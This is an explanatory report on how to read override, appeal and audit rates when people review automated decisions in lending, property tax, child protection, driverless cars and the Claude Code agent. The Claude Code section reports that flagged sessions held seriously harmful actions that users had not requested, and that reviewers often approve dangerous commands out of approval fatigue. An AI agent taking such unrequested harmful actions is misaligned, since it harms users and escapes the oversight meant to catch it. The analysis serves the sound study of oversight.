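Staff do not always have the smaller gap in child protection either. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, found that giving workers access to an algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-scoring children. The paper suggests that a low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. This is compatible with the Allegheny result, because staff and software can each correct some of the other's unfairness. The experiment compared workers with the tool to workers without it, whereas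 Stapleton and colleagues compared workers with the tool to the tool alone.

### Who appeals a property valuation

Appeals against property valuations are unusually good for testing whether the people who appeal are the ones who received wrong decisions. US local governments tax a home on its assessed value, an official estimate of its market price, and larger counties usually produce these estimates with computer models. When a home sells, researchers can check the estimate against the sale price, whether or not anyone appealed.

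In *The Assessment Gap*, Avenancio-León and Howard (2022) made this comparison across most of the United States. Among homes subject to the same local taxes, assessed values were 12.7% higher relative to sale price for Black homeowners than for white homeowners. Just over half of the gap for Black and Hispanic homeowners together arose between neighbourhoods, because the valuations responded too little to local conditions that affect prices. Assessors usually don't know a homeowner's race, so the gap could have arisen without anyone intending it.

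In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, Black homeowners appealed less often, although they would have appealed more often if appeals followed errors. Avenancio-León and Howard used appeals from 2002 to 2015 and compared homeowners in the same year and the same small area, typically home to about 1,200 people.

| | County average | Black homeowners compared with white neighbours |
|---|---|---|
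| Appealed in a given year | 14.6% | 1.1 points lower |
| Won, if they appealed | 67.4% | 2.2 points lower |
| Cut in assessed value, if they won | 12.0% | 0.48 points smaller |

Each difference is small, but they compound. Multiplying the county averages gives an expected cut of 1.18% a year per homeowner, including those who never appeal. Subtracting the differences from the averages before multiplying gives 1.01%. This is 0.17 points lower, close to the 0.2 points the researchers estimated directly. Over 14 years, the median time people own a home there, 0.2 points a year adds up to 2.8%, or about half of the gap between Black and white neighbours. The researchers acknowledge that this calculation is rough, because it ignores how people decide whether to appeal again.

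Pappas (2025), Cook County's treasurer, found a far larger gap in *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System*. Between 2021 and 2023, homeowners contested 35.5% of valuations in majority-white areas, 14.1% in majority-Latino areas and 10.9% in majority-Black areas. She compared whole neighbourhoods, which differ in many ways besides race. Majority-white areas are richer on average and have more condominiums, whose associations often appeal for every owner in the building. Many homeowners in poorer parts of Chicago also had their valuations lowered in 2021, so they had less reason to appeal. The gap persisted among areas with similar incomes, but it would be a mistake to attribute all 25 points to race when neighbours differed by about one point.

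Most of the gap that Pappas found comes from differences in who files appeals. In years when the county revalued homes, 48% of appeals succeeded in majority-white areas and 44% in majority-Black areas, and appeals reduced the value of the homes involved by a similar percentage in both. An audit of the appeals office alone would therefore have missed most of the inequality.

Appeals can also hurt people who don't file. Illinois property taxes are largely zero-sum, so when one owner's bill falls, others pay more. In the earlier example, group B would have been left with its 90 mistakes and also paid part of the cost of correcting group A's 40.

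### Why some homeowners don't appeal

*Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals* (Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon, 2024) found that Black and Hispanic homeowners in Indianapolis were 16% less likely than others to appeal without help, even though they were 75% more likely to say they would like to. Lack of interest therefore doesn't explain the gap. Only 40% of Black and Hispanic homeowners had known that they could appeal, compared with 64% of other homeowners.

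The researchers randomly offered some homeowners information on how much people typically save by appealing. A second group also received a step-by-step guide, and a third received the information, the guide and a kind of insurance that paid out if an appeal saved them less than $75. The information alone didn't persuade Black and Hispanic homeowners to appeal, but adding the insurance to the guide raised their appeal rate by 14.4 points. The other homeowners responded to the information but not to the insurance. Holz and colleagues infer that many Black and Hispanic homeowners expected the county to treat them unfairly, since the insurance was worth most to people who thought they would get little from an appeal.

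Those fears may have been justified. The offers led many more people in both groups to appeal, but produced additional successful appeals only among the other homeowners. The insurance may have attracted people with weak cases, because it paid out when an appeal achieved little. That wouldn't affect the results of a second experiment, in which Holz and colleagues wrote to county assessors asking for help with an appeal. Assessors were less likely to answer Black and Hispanic homeowners, even those who said they had evidence that their valuation was too high.

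Women in Indianapolis also appealed less than men, but for a different reason. Information about the typical savings was enough to close that gap. A county could not tell from the two low appeal rates alone that one group mainly needed better information and the other had reason to doubt that an appeal would be fair.

Making appeals easier may widen a gap between groups. In Dallas County, Texas, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues gave 645 households a website with instructions and evidence for an appeal, and also gave half of them a chatbot (*Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, 2026). The chatbot raised the share who appealed without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. The increase was smaller among less-advantaged households, although the evidence for that difference is only suggestive.

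Insurers and online platforms would find it harder to test their own appeals this way. They have no later sale price to show whether they should have paid for a scan or left a post up, so experts would have to re-examine a sample of the decisions. Insurers and platforms would also need to know which group each person belongs to, and platforms often don't know their users' race.

### Exceptions for customers the bank knows

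In lending, an override can benefit the applicant, as when a loan officer approves someone who scored below the cut-off. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex when they make these exceptions.

Exceptions can favour one group even if the officers who grant them aren't prejudiced. Officers may know more about people who already bank with them, or find it harder to turn them down. Suppose 1,000 applicants from each group score below the cut-off, and 300 of those in group A are existing customers, compared with 100 in group B. If officers approve 20% of existing customers and 2% of everyone else in both groups, they will approve 74 applicants from group A and 38 from group B.

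| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved existing customers | 60 of 300 | 20 of 100 |
| Approved strangers | 14 of 700 | 18 of 900 |
| All low-side overrides | 74 of 1,000 (7.4%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |

Group A gets nearly twice as many exceptions, although group makes no difference to how the officers treat existing customers or how they treat strangers. The bank could defend this if having an account helps to predict repayment, as large deposits might. It would have a much weaker defence if the officers were just being kind to people they recognised. The reason codes do little to show which explanation is right, because officers could enter "long-standing customer" in either case.

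A reviewer could look for refused applicants in group B who had the same scores and comparable savings as those approved in group A, and ask why officers refused them. If nobody asked these applicants for the documents that got a familiar customer's application approved, the officers' extra information results from unequal treatment.

Repayment records can help, but comparing the groups' average default rates can mislead. If 9% of borrowers approved by exception default in group A and 3% in group B, the officers may have demanded more of group B. They may also have applied the same standard to both groups, with more very safe applicants in group B. The comparison should be between the riskiest applicants officers were willing to approve in each group, and averages don't identify them.

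Banning low-side overrides would remove this favouritism, but it could also make lending less fair. If the score underrates people in group B because they have short credit histories, an officer who approves them after looking at their rent payments may be correcting a mistake.

### Comparing errors group by group

The strongest evidence of unfairness comes from drawing reviewed cases at random from each group and finding out which outputs were wrong. This gives an error rate, a detection rate and a false-override rate for each group. Suppose a bank does this for 1,000 officer-reviewed refusals from each group.

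| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals by the software | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong refusals that officers overrode | 40 | 40 |
| Correct refusals that officers overrode | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Error rate | 5% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 40% |
| False-override rate | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 10 | 60 |

The override rates are identical, but officers leave six times as many wrong refusals in group B. The software has a higher error rate for this group, and the officers detect a smaller share of its mistakes. The bank would need to fix both problems. Equal error rates alone would still have left more mistakes in group B, although the software's extra mistakes would have done little lasting harm if officers had caught them all.

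A lower detection rate for group B doesn't prove that officers are prejudiced, because group B's mistakes may be harder to see. For example, they may come from missing records instead of mistyped salaries. The bank could check by comparing detection rates for the same kind of mistake in both groups. This requires a large sample, because 1,000 refusals in group A include only 50 mistakes.

The bank also has to examine approvals. Suppose the software refused 1,000 people in each group, 100 of them wrongly, and correctly approved 1,900 people in group A but only 400 in group B. It then wrongly refused 5% of the 2,000 qualified applicants in group A and 20% of the 500 in group B. A qualified applicant in group B was four times as likely to be refused, even though a tenth of the refusals were wrong in both groups. Wrong approvals matter too, because a group that receives more loans it can't repay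 may suffer for it later.

All of these comparisons can be unfair if the standard for what counts as a mistake is unfair. If loan officers have always been harsher on group B, an audit that treats their past decisions as correct will count the software as accurate when it repeats them.

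## What a rise or fall over time can mean

An organisation that tracks its override rate for several years can compare the current rate with earlier ones, which avoids some of the problems of comparing different organisations. But the software, the staff, the cases and the way the organisation counts overrides can all change from year to year.

### Two explanations for the same fall

Suppose a bank's override rate falls from 6% to 3% in a year. For simplicity, assume officers never override a correct output, so the override rate is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors they catch. In the first year, 10% of outputs were wrong and officers caught 60% of those errors.

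| | First year | Second year, if the system improved | Second year, if detection got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Override rate | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Missed errors as a share of all outputs | 4% | 2% | 7% |

The bank's graph would look the same in both cases, although missed errors fall by half in one and rise by three quarters in the other.

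The software may also have improved while officers became worse at catching its errors. Officers either override a wrong output or miss it, so the share of outputs that are missed errors is the error rate minus the override rate. With an override rate of 3%, missed errors are below their old level of 4% only if the error rate is now below 7%. At exactly 7%, officers would catch only 43% of errors, but the better software would make up for it. To learn whether decisions have improved, the bank therefore needs only a random audit large enough to show whether the error rate is above or below 7%.

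### Causes and the traces they leave

Several other things can move an override rate, and most of them leave some trace in the organisation's records.

| Cause | What to look for |
|---|---|
| A better system | Overrides fall for most reviewers soon after a release, mainly for the mistakes it fixed, and random audits find fewer errors |
| Learned trust | Each reviewer's rate falls gradually with experience, even between releases |
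| Falling vigilance | Rates fall during a shift, reviews get shorter, and audits find more missed errors |
| New staff | The average changes, but reviewers who stayed keep their old rates |
| A different mix of cases | The overall rate changes, but the rate for each type of case doesn't |
| Full automation of easy cases | Staff review fewer outputs and override a larger share of them |
| New rules or a new interface | The rate jumps on the day of the change |
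| A new way of counting | The reported rate jumps, but the final decisions stay the same |

Learned trust and falling vigilance are the hardest to tell apart, because both reduce overrides gradually and shorten reviews. An officer who has learned that the model handles salaried employees well may sensibly spend less time on them and more on the self-employed. Her override rate may fall, but she should catch at least as many mistakes in the self-employed files as before. A less vigilant officer will probably miss more of them. The bank should therefore look at how well officers catch mistakes in the difficult files and how long they spend on them, instead of the average review time.

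New staff can change the rate even if nobody changes their habits. If ten officers each override 6% of outputs, and five are replaced by officers who override 2%, the average falls to 4%. The newcomers may be missing mistakes, or they may be less inclined to overrule a sound model. People differ in how well they find rare targets, as the title of *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* suggests.

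Automating the easy cases can make a system look much worse. Suppose a bank's officers review 800 easy files and override 1% of them, and review 200 hard files and override 15%. That makes 38 overrides in 1,000 reviews, or 3.8%. If the bank stops reviewing the easy files, the override rate rises to 15%, although the model and the officers are the same. The bank also loses the eight overrides in the easy files, so any mistakes those overrides would have corrected now reach customers.

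A rule that requires a supervisor's signature for every override will probably reduce the rate at once, and a staff target like naviHealth's can do the same. A change in what is counted can also have a large effect. If a bank excluded applicants near the cut-off from its figures, as the OCC found some banks doing, its reported rate may rise when it starts to include them. A graph also shouldn't present the two KFF reversal rates for Medicare Advantage as a trend, because they differ in both coverage and weighting.

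Appeal rates change for similar reasons. A benefit office may receive fewer appeals because it makes fewer mistakes, or because it has moved its refusal letters to an online account that claimants rarely open. A graph will also show a false fall in the most recent months if some people refused then still have time to appeal.

### When a rising rate is good news

The second explanation for the fall in the bank's override rate also works in reverse, since the rate can rise because officers detect more errors. If the error rate stays at 10% and training raises the detection rate from 30% to 60%, the override rate doubles from 3% to 6%, and missed errors fall from 7% of outputs to 4%. A manager who rewarded low override rates would penalise the officers for this improvement.

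Override rates can also rise temporarily because staff don't yet trust a new system, as the OCC and the FDIC both accepted. Many of the extra overrides may reverse correct outputs. If unfamiliarity is the cause, the rate should fall again within months, and a bank that introduces the system one branch at a time should see the same rise and fall in each branch after that branch starts using it.

An ageing model would produce a different pattern. If a model built during strong growth performs poorly in a recession, as the FDIC warned it might, the override rate would rise gradually and stay high, and repayment records would increasingly show that the officers were right.

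### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

The detection rate may depend on the error rate, unlike in the opening example, because people find it harder to notice something they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005) by asking people to look for a target, such as a tool, in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to a later summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

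Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it occurs in trained professionals as well as untrained volunteers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers. It also cites studies in which drivers were less likely to notice road hazards when the hazards became rare.

A better system can therefore lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of its remaining mistakes. In the bank's case, suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, and officers who now see fewer mistakes catch 50% of them instead of 60%. The override rate falls to 2.5%, and officers miss errors in another 2.5% of outputs. That is more than the 2% they would have missed if they had still caught 60% of mistakes, but less than the original 4%. Missed errors would return to 4% of outputs only if officers missed 80% of the remaining mistakes.

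The experiment gives a similar result. In 1,000 images, people would miss 35 of 500 common targets but only three of ten rare ones. Reducing a model's mistakes still reduces the number that people miss, but by less than it would if their detection rate stayed constant. A bank that measured this rate when its model was new shouldn't assume it still holds after the model improves.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading explanation of this effect that involves two thresholds. One is how much evidence a person needs before deciding that something is the target, and the other is how long they search before giving up. As targets become rare, people demand more evidence, so they miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. For a loan officer, that would mean fewer correct overrides and fewer mistaken ones. The override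 rate could then fall faster than the error rate.

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is and what causes it. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many misses are hasty responses that people correct if given the chance. If so, an organisation could recover some missed errors by letting reviewers withdraw an acceptance a few seconds later. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the misses to drifting attention, based on a study of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. Letting reviewers withdraw an acceptance would help less in that case, because someone who wasn't paying attention may not realise they missed anything.

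Some kinds of mistake may be much rarer than others, and reviewers may be more likely to miss them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes psychologist Stephen Mitroff's study of a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases, but spotted the 30 rarest items, each of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time, in only 27%. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, a loan officer who reliably notices mistyped salaries could easily miss a fault that affects one file in 1,000.

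It is uncertain how far this applies to office work. Reviewing a loan file differs from searching a cluttered image, and office reviewers often never learn whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues cite recent experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying blood cells in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback on their answers. In some classification tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and counted more things as targets when clear examples became scarce. A loan officer who no longer sees glaring mistakes might similarly start to override borderline decisions that she used to accept. Her override rate could then stay at 6% while the system improved, because mistaken overrides had replaced the correct ones.

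### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a current example of changing oversight. It writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file, so a refusal was a kind of override. Users could also turn on automatic approval or interrupt the agent while it worked.

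Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (users with around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. The first row is a share of sessions and the second is a share of turns, so the two can't be added together.

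The first row alone suggests that people supervise the agent less as they gain experience, while the second suggests they supervise it more. Anthropic explains the difference as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, anyone who counted only refused prompts would wrongly conclude that experienced users had stopped supervising, because a session with automatic approval contains no prompts to refuse.

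This explanation is plausible, but users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or corrected something. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. People who reached 750 sessions had also chosen to keep using the product, so they may have trusted it more from the start. Following the same people from their first session would show how much their behaviour changed.

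The overall interruption rate could fall even if no user interrupted less often. According to Anthropic, the number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Suppose newer users interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users 9%, and each group accounts for half of all turns. The overall rate is 7%. If newer users' share then rises to three quarters of turns, the overall rate falls to 6%.

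Figures from Anthropic's own staff come closer to showing a real improvement. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A fall in interventions is more reassuring when results also improve. However, Claude itself judged whether the tasks succeeded, and the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure appears to cover all kinds of sessions.

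Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so the same people can be much more critical of one kind of output than another. An earlier approval rate for prompts was 93%, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. If both approval rates count the same thing, refusals fell from 7% to 3%, similar to the bank's fall from 6% to 3%.

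A fall in the refusal rate may mean that the agent proposed fewer bad commands or that users stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the latter approval fatigue. The mix of prompts probably changed too. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands through without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. If users exempted mainly routine commands, the remaining prompts should have been riskier and the refusal rate should have risen. But if the users who refused most often moved to other settings, the rate could have fallen.

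None of these rates measures how many harmful commands users approved. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and users refuse 2.9% of prompts for other reasons, such as a clumsy solution. The refusal rate would be 3% if they also caught every dangerous command and 2.9% if they caught none, so a complete failure to notice danger would hardly show on a graph.

To test detection directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

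That decline looks like falling vigilance, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so it compares different people. Those who went through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which could have made them less careful than a developer with something to lose, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it used the test to argue for replacing the prompts. Even so, 13.6% is so low that it would be unwise to treat an approved prompt as evidence that a command was safe.

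Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, so manual approval doesn't stop every harmful action. This figure relies on grading by another AI model, and flagged sessions are not a random sample, so the share of all sessions with such an action could be far lower.

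Future approval rates will be hard to compare with these. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. In this mode, software checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. The agent returns to manual approval if the software blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Many of the remaining prompts will therefore come from unusual sessions or from users who chose to keep approving by hand, and a higher refusal rate after that date wouldn't show that the agent had got worse.

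### Driverless-car disengagements

When a company tests a driverless car with a safety driver on board, a disengagement occurs when either the driver or the system ends automated driving. California used to make companies report disengagements, and the public reports gave outsiders a simple way to follow each company's progress, since a driver should need to take over less often as the car improves.

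But drivers take over for many reasons. The old rule covered any deactivation of automated driving, including routine and precautionary ones, according to the *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' explanation of its new rules. Companies and others who commented on the draft objected to reporting so many events unrelated to safety. The department agreed that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and dropped them.

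The companies' objection is sound, even though they had an obvious interest in getting rid of a figure that could embarrass them. Suppose two companies each test their cars for 100,000 miles. The first tests on quiet suburban roads, tells its drivers to take over only when a crash seems likely, and reports ten disengagements. The second tests in a city centre, tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and reports 100. The second company's rate is ten times as high, but its cars may be better and its testing is probably safer.

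A single company's takeover rate may also rise while its software improves, if it moves its tests from the suburbs to the city. The company can also lower the rate by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which might cause an accident. Precautionary takeovers still have some value as evidence because some of them prevent crashes. The old count did not separate those from routine takeovers, such as when a driver parked for lunch.

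California adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies that test on public roads must report:

- each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably, with the time, place and cause
- each time a driverless car gets stuck and needs a person's help to move, including how long it was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle
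- hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour, if the car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second
- the miles each car drives in automated mode

Under the California DMV's regulation, these duties begin 120 days after the rules take effect, and the reports are monthly. Companies must report a system failure even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened without the driver.

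The new figures are more useful because some of them don't depend on a driver's caution. Sensors record hard braking whether or not anyone was worried. Hard braking can be the right response, such as when a child is in the road, but companies must also report how the system classified what it braked for, including "no recognized object", which should help identify false alarms. The reports on stuck cars also cover cars without a safety driver. These cars can't have driver takeovers, so a company that switched to fully driverless testing could report none, however badly its cars drove.

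Companies still have to judge what counts as a system failure. If every sensor works but the car misjudges a cyclist and the driver takes over, one company might call this a software failure and another a precaution. Failure rates will also be difficult to compare across different kinds of road, because companies have to report the location of each failure but only the total miles for each car. A reader could count the failures in central San Francisco without knowing how many miles the cars drove there. The new figures also can't be used to continue the old series, because a fall from 100 disengagements to ten system failures could come entirely from the narrower definition.

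### Reading a series

A useful graph marks the date of every software release, new rule, interface change and change in counting method. If the rate jumps on one of those dates, the change is a likely cause, but the effects of two changes in the same week are hard to separate. A bank can isolate the effect of a new model by keeping the old one on a random share of files for a few weeks after the release. If officers override the old model at 6% and the new one at 3% during the same weeks, neither new staff nor a seasonal change in applicants can explain the gap. If the bank changes its definition of an override, it should recalculate the earlier years from the original log or start a new line on the graph.

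The next step is to hold the mix of cases constant. Suppose a bank reviews 1,000 files a year.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Simple files | 800, with 16 overrides (2%) | 500, with 5 overrides (1%) |
| Complex files | 200, with 24 overrides (12%) | 500, with 50 overrides (10%) |
| All files | 40 overrides (4%) | 55 overrides (5.5%) |

The overall rate rose even though it fell for both types of file, because complex files made up a larger share of those the bank reviewed. To correct for this, the bank can apply the second year's rates to the first year's 800 simple and 200 complex files. Officers would then have made 28 overrides, so the adjusted rate fell from 4% to 2.8%. This correction works only if the categories mean the same thing in both years. If the model itself labels files as simple or complex, a new version may sort them differently.

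When the numbers are small, a rate can also rise or fall by chance. The table uses 95% confidence intervals to show how uncertain the bank's original fall from 6% to 3% is.

| Reviews in each year | Range for the 6% rate | Range for the 3% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8% to 12.5% | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.7% to 7.6% | 2.1% to 4.3% |
| 10,000 | 5.6% to 6.5% | 2.7% to 3.4% |

With 100 reviews, a fall in the override rate from 6% to 3% is a fall from six overrides to three. If the true rate stayed at 6%, the bank would still see three or fewer about one time in seven. A branch with a true rate of 3% would have no overrides in 100 reviews about one time in 20, so a count of zero does not show that the true rate is zero.

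These ranges assume that each review is independent, which is rarely quite true. If one sceptical officer makes half of a branch's overrides, the rate may fall sharply in the month she goes on holiday. The bank can check for this by recalculating the trend with one officer left out at a time. If leaving out one officer makes the fall disappear, the bank should look at that officer's files before it attributes the fall to the software.

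## Checks that make the rates interpretable

A change in the override rate does not show how many mistakes staff are missing. The override rate depends on the error rate, the detection rate and the false-override rate. An organisation that has measured two of these for the same set of outputs can work out the third from the override rate. Until then, it has little reason to treat a high or low override rate as a good or bad sign. Measuring them takes a lot of work, because it usually means reviewing files that staff have already accepted.

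### A random audit

Suppose a bank's officers review 10,000 outputs and override 500. Experienced staff who had no part in those decisions then re-examine a random sample of 200 overrides and find that 120 were justified. They also re-examine a random sample of 400 of the 9,500 accepted outputs and find that 12 were wrong.

If 60% of the audited overrides were justified, then about 300 of the 500 total overrides were justified. If 3% of the audited acceptances were wrong, officers missed about 285 errors among the 9,500 total acceptances.

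| | Overridden | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 300 | 285 | 585 |
| Correct outputs | 200 | 9,215 | 9,415 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The error rate is therefore about 5.9%, the detection rate 51% (300 of 585) and the false-override rate 2.1% (200 of 9,415). Two in five of the officers' overrides replace a correct output with a wrong one, but review still reduces the number of wrong decisions from 585 to 485.

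The 285 is the weakest of these numbers because it comes from only 12 mistakes. A simple 95% confidence interval for it runs from roughly 130 to 440, so the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. (A method better suited to small counts gives about 160 to 490 missed errors.)

A larger sample narrows the interval for missed errors. If the auditors check 1,600 accepted outputs and again find 3% wrong, the interval shrinks to roughly 210 to 360. At half an hour per file, that takes 800 hours of expert time instead of 200. Whether the larger audit is worth the money depends on what the bank wants to decide. The ICO expects organisations to document their sampling method, sample size and acceptable error rate (*Human review*, part of its AI audit toolkit). Suppose the bank had set its limit at 5%. The smaller audit puts the system's error rate between about 4.3% and 7.4%,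 so the system could be above or below the limit. The larger audit puts the rate between 5.1% and 6.6%, so the system fails.

Extra auditing time should go to accepted outputs, because each of the 400 audited acceptances represents about 24 acceptances, while each audited override represents only 2.5 overrides. One more mistake among the audited acceptances would have added about 24 to the estimate of missed errors. Even if the audit had found no mistakes among them, up to about 0.75% of accepted outputs, or 71 of the 9,500, could still be wrong.

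### Verification bias

An analyst who pools the 600 audited files without scaling them up will overestimate both the detection rate and the error rate. The files contain 132 wrong outputs, of which officers overrode 120, so the detection rate appears to be 91% instead of 51%. The error rate appears to be 22% instead of 5.9%, because overrides make up a third of the audited files but only a twentieth of all outputs.

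Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors often recommend a biopsy only when a scan looks abnormal, so they learn little about disease in people whose scans look normal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 100 of 500 patients have abnormal scans. Doctors biopsy 75 of these patients and find disease in 50. They biopsy only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in five. Among biopsied patients the scan seems to catch 91% of disease, but correcting for the patients who were not biopsied lowers the figure to 57%.

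The usual correction comes from Begg and Greenes, who described it in 1983. It takes the share of verified patients who had the disease, separately for each test result, and applies it to the unverified patients with the same result, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains. The bank's auditors did the same thing. Let *R* be the number of overrides and *A* the number of accepted outputs. If a share *j* of the audited overrides were justified and a share *m* of the audited acceptances were wrong, then

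detection rate = *Rj* ÷ (*Rj* + *Am*)

The correction can fail if something other than the test result influenced who had a biopsy. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that other information about the patient can bias the results. A bank can avoid this problem by choosing the files it audits at random. If it audited only the accepted files that customers had complained about, it could not use the formula. The error rate among appealed Medicare Advantage denials was a poor guide to the other denials for the same reason.

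The formula is also unreliable when the audit finds very few missed errors. If doctors in the example had found disease in one, rather than five, of the 40 patients with normal scans, the corrected figure would have been 87%. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no missed cases and so reported a corrected figure of 100%. One missed case would have reduced that figure to 70%. In a study of heart scans that found 32 missed cases, finding seven fewer or eight more would have changed the result by only three points. The bank should therefore judge its audit by how many mistakes it found among accepted outputs as well as by how many files the auditors read.

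Researchers have often overlooked verification bias in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had verification bias that the researchers hadn't recognised.

Auditors can find more mistakes per hour if they concentrate on doubtful files, and the EDPS recommends more scrutiny where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. They then have to weight each checked file by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose 1,500 of the 9,500 accepted outputs had low confidence scores. Auditors check 300 of these and find 15 wrong, then check 100 of the other 8,000 and find one wrong. Each checked low-confidence file represents five files and each of the other checked files represents 80, so the estimate is 155 missed errors (75 + 80). Without the weights, applying the rate of 16 mistakes in 400 files to all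 9,500 would give 380. Even the weighted estimate is uncertain, since more than half of it comes from a single file.

### Decisions nobody appealed

The same method works for appeals if the bank samples appealed refusals, unappealed refusals and approvals separately. Suppose it has 2,000 refusals, 60 of them appealed, and 8,000 approvals.

| | Decisions | Audited | Wrong in the audit | Estimated wrong decisions |
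|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed refusals | 60 | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Unappealed refusals | 1,940 | 200 | 10 | 97 |
| Approvals | 8,000 | 400 | 8 | 160 |
| Total | 10,000 | 660 | 33 | 272 |

Customers had appealed only 15 of the 272 wrong decisions. Most of the other 257 were approvals, which the inspector general's audit of Medicare Advantage denials was not designed to examine. For loans, "wrong" has to mean that the decision broke the bank's rules or relied on incorrect facts, because an auditor can't tell from the file whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

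Auditing favourable decisions can harm the people concerned. A bank that finds it wrongly refused a loan can still offer it, but when a benefit office finds a wrong award, the claimant may lose money only because her file was sampled. The office could promise to use the audit only for measurement unless it finds fraud, but it would then knowingly leave some wrong awards in place.

Audits also come too late for many people. The EDPS points out that audits usually sample decisions that have already taken effect, and that people whose files are not sampled may never learn of a mistake.

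### When auditors disagree

All these estimates assume that the auditors are right. Suppose only four of the 400 accepted outputs in the first example were wrong, and the auditors found all four but also misjudged 2% of the 396 correct ones. They would still report 12 mistakes, and the bank would estimate 285 missed errors when the true number was about 95. When mistakes are rare, even a careful auditor may flag more correct outputs than wrong ones, because there are so many correct outputs to misjudge.

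The bank could have another auditor independently re-examine every file marked as wrong, along with some of those marked as correct. A high overall agreement rate shouldn't reassure the bank, because two auditors who each marked 3% of files as wrong at random would still agree on 94% of files. Auditors shouldn't know which outputs officers overrode, because they may be inclined to back their colleagues.

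In some tasks, experts can disagree without anyone being mistaken. The EDPS gives the example of toxic language, which different communities judge differently. For such tasks, a platform could report a range. If three auditors read 400 of 9,500 accepted outputs, all three might agree that six were wrong, while at least one might object to each of 20. The platform would then estimate between about 140 and 475 missed errors among the 9,500, before allowing for sampling error.

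For some of these decisions, a range this wide may show that the error rate has no real meaning. In that case, overrides don't reveal errors either, and the platform should describe its override rate only as a rate of disagreement.

### Seeded errors

A bank can test detection more directly by planting known mistakes. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts realistic fake threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals. According to the EDPS, screeners immediately learn whether they caught each one. Anthropic ran a similar test with a dangerous command.

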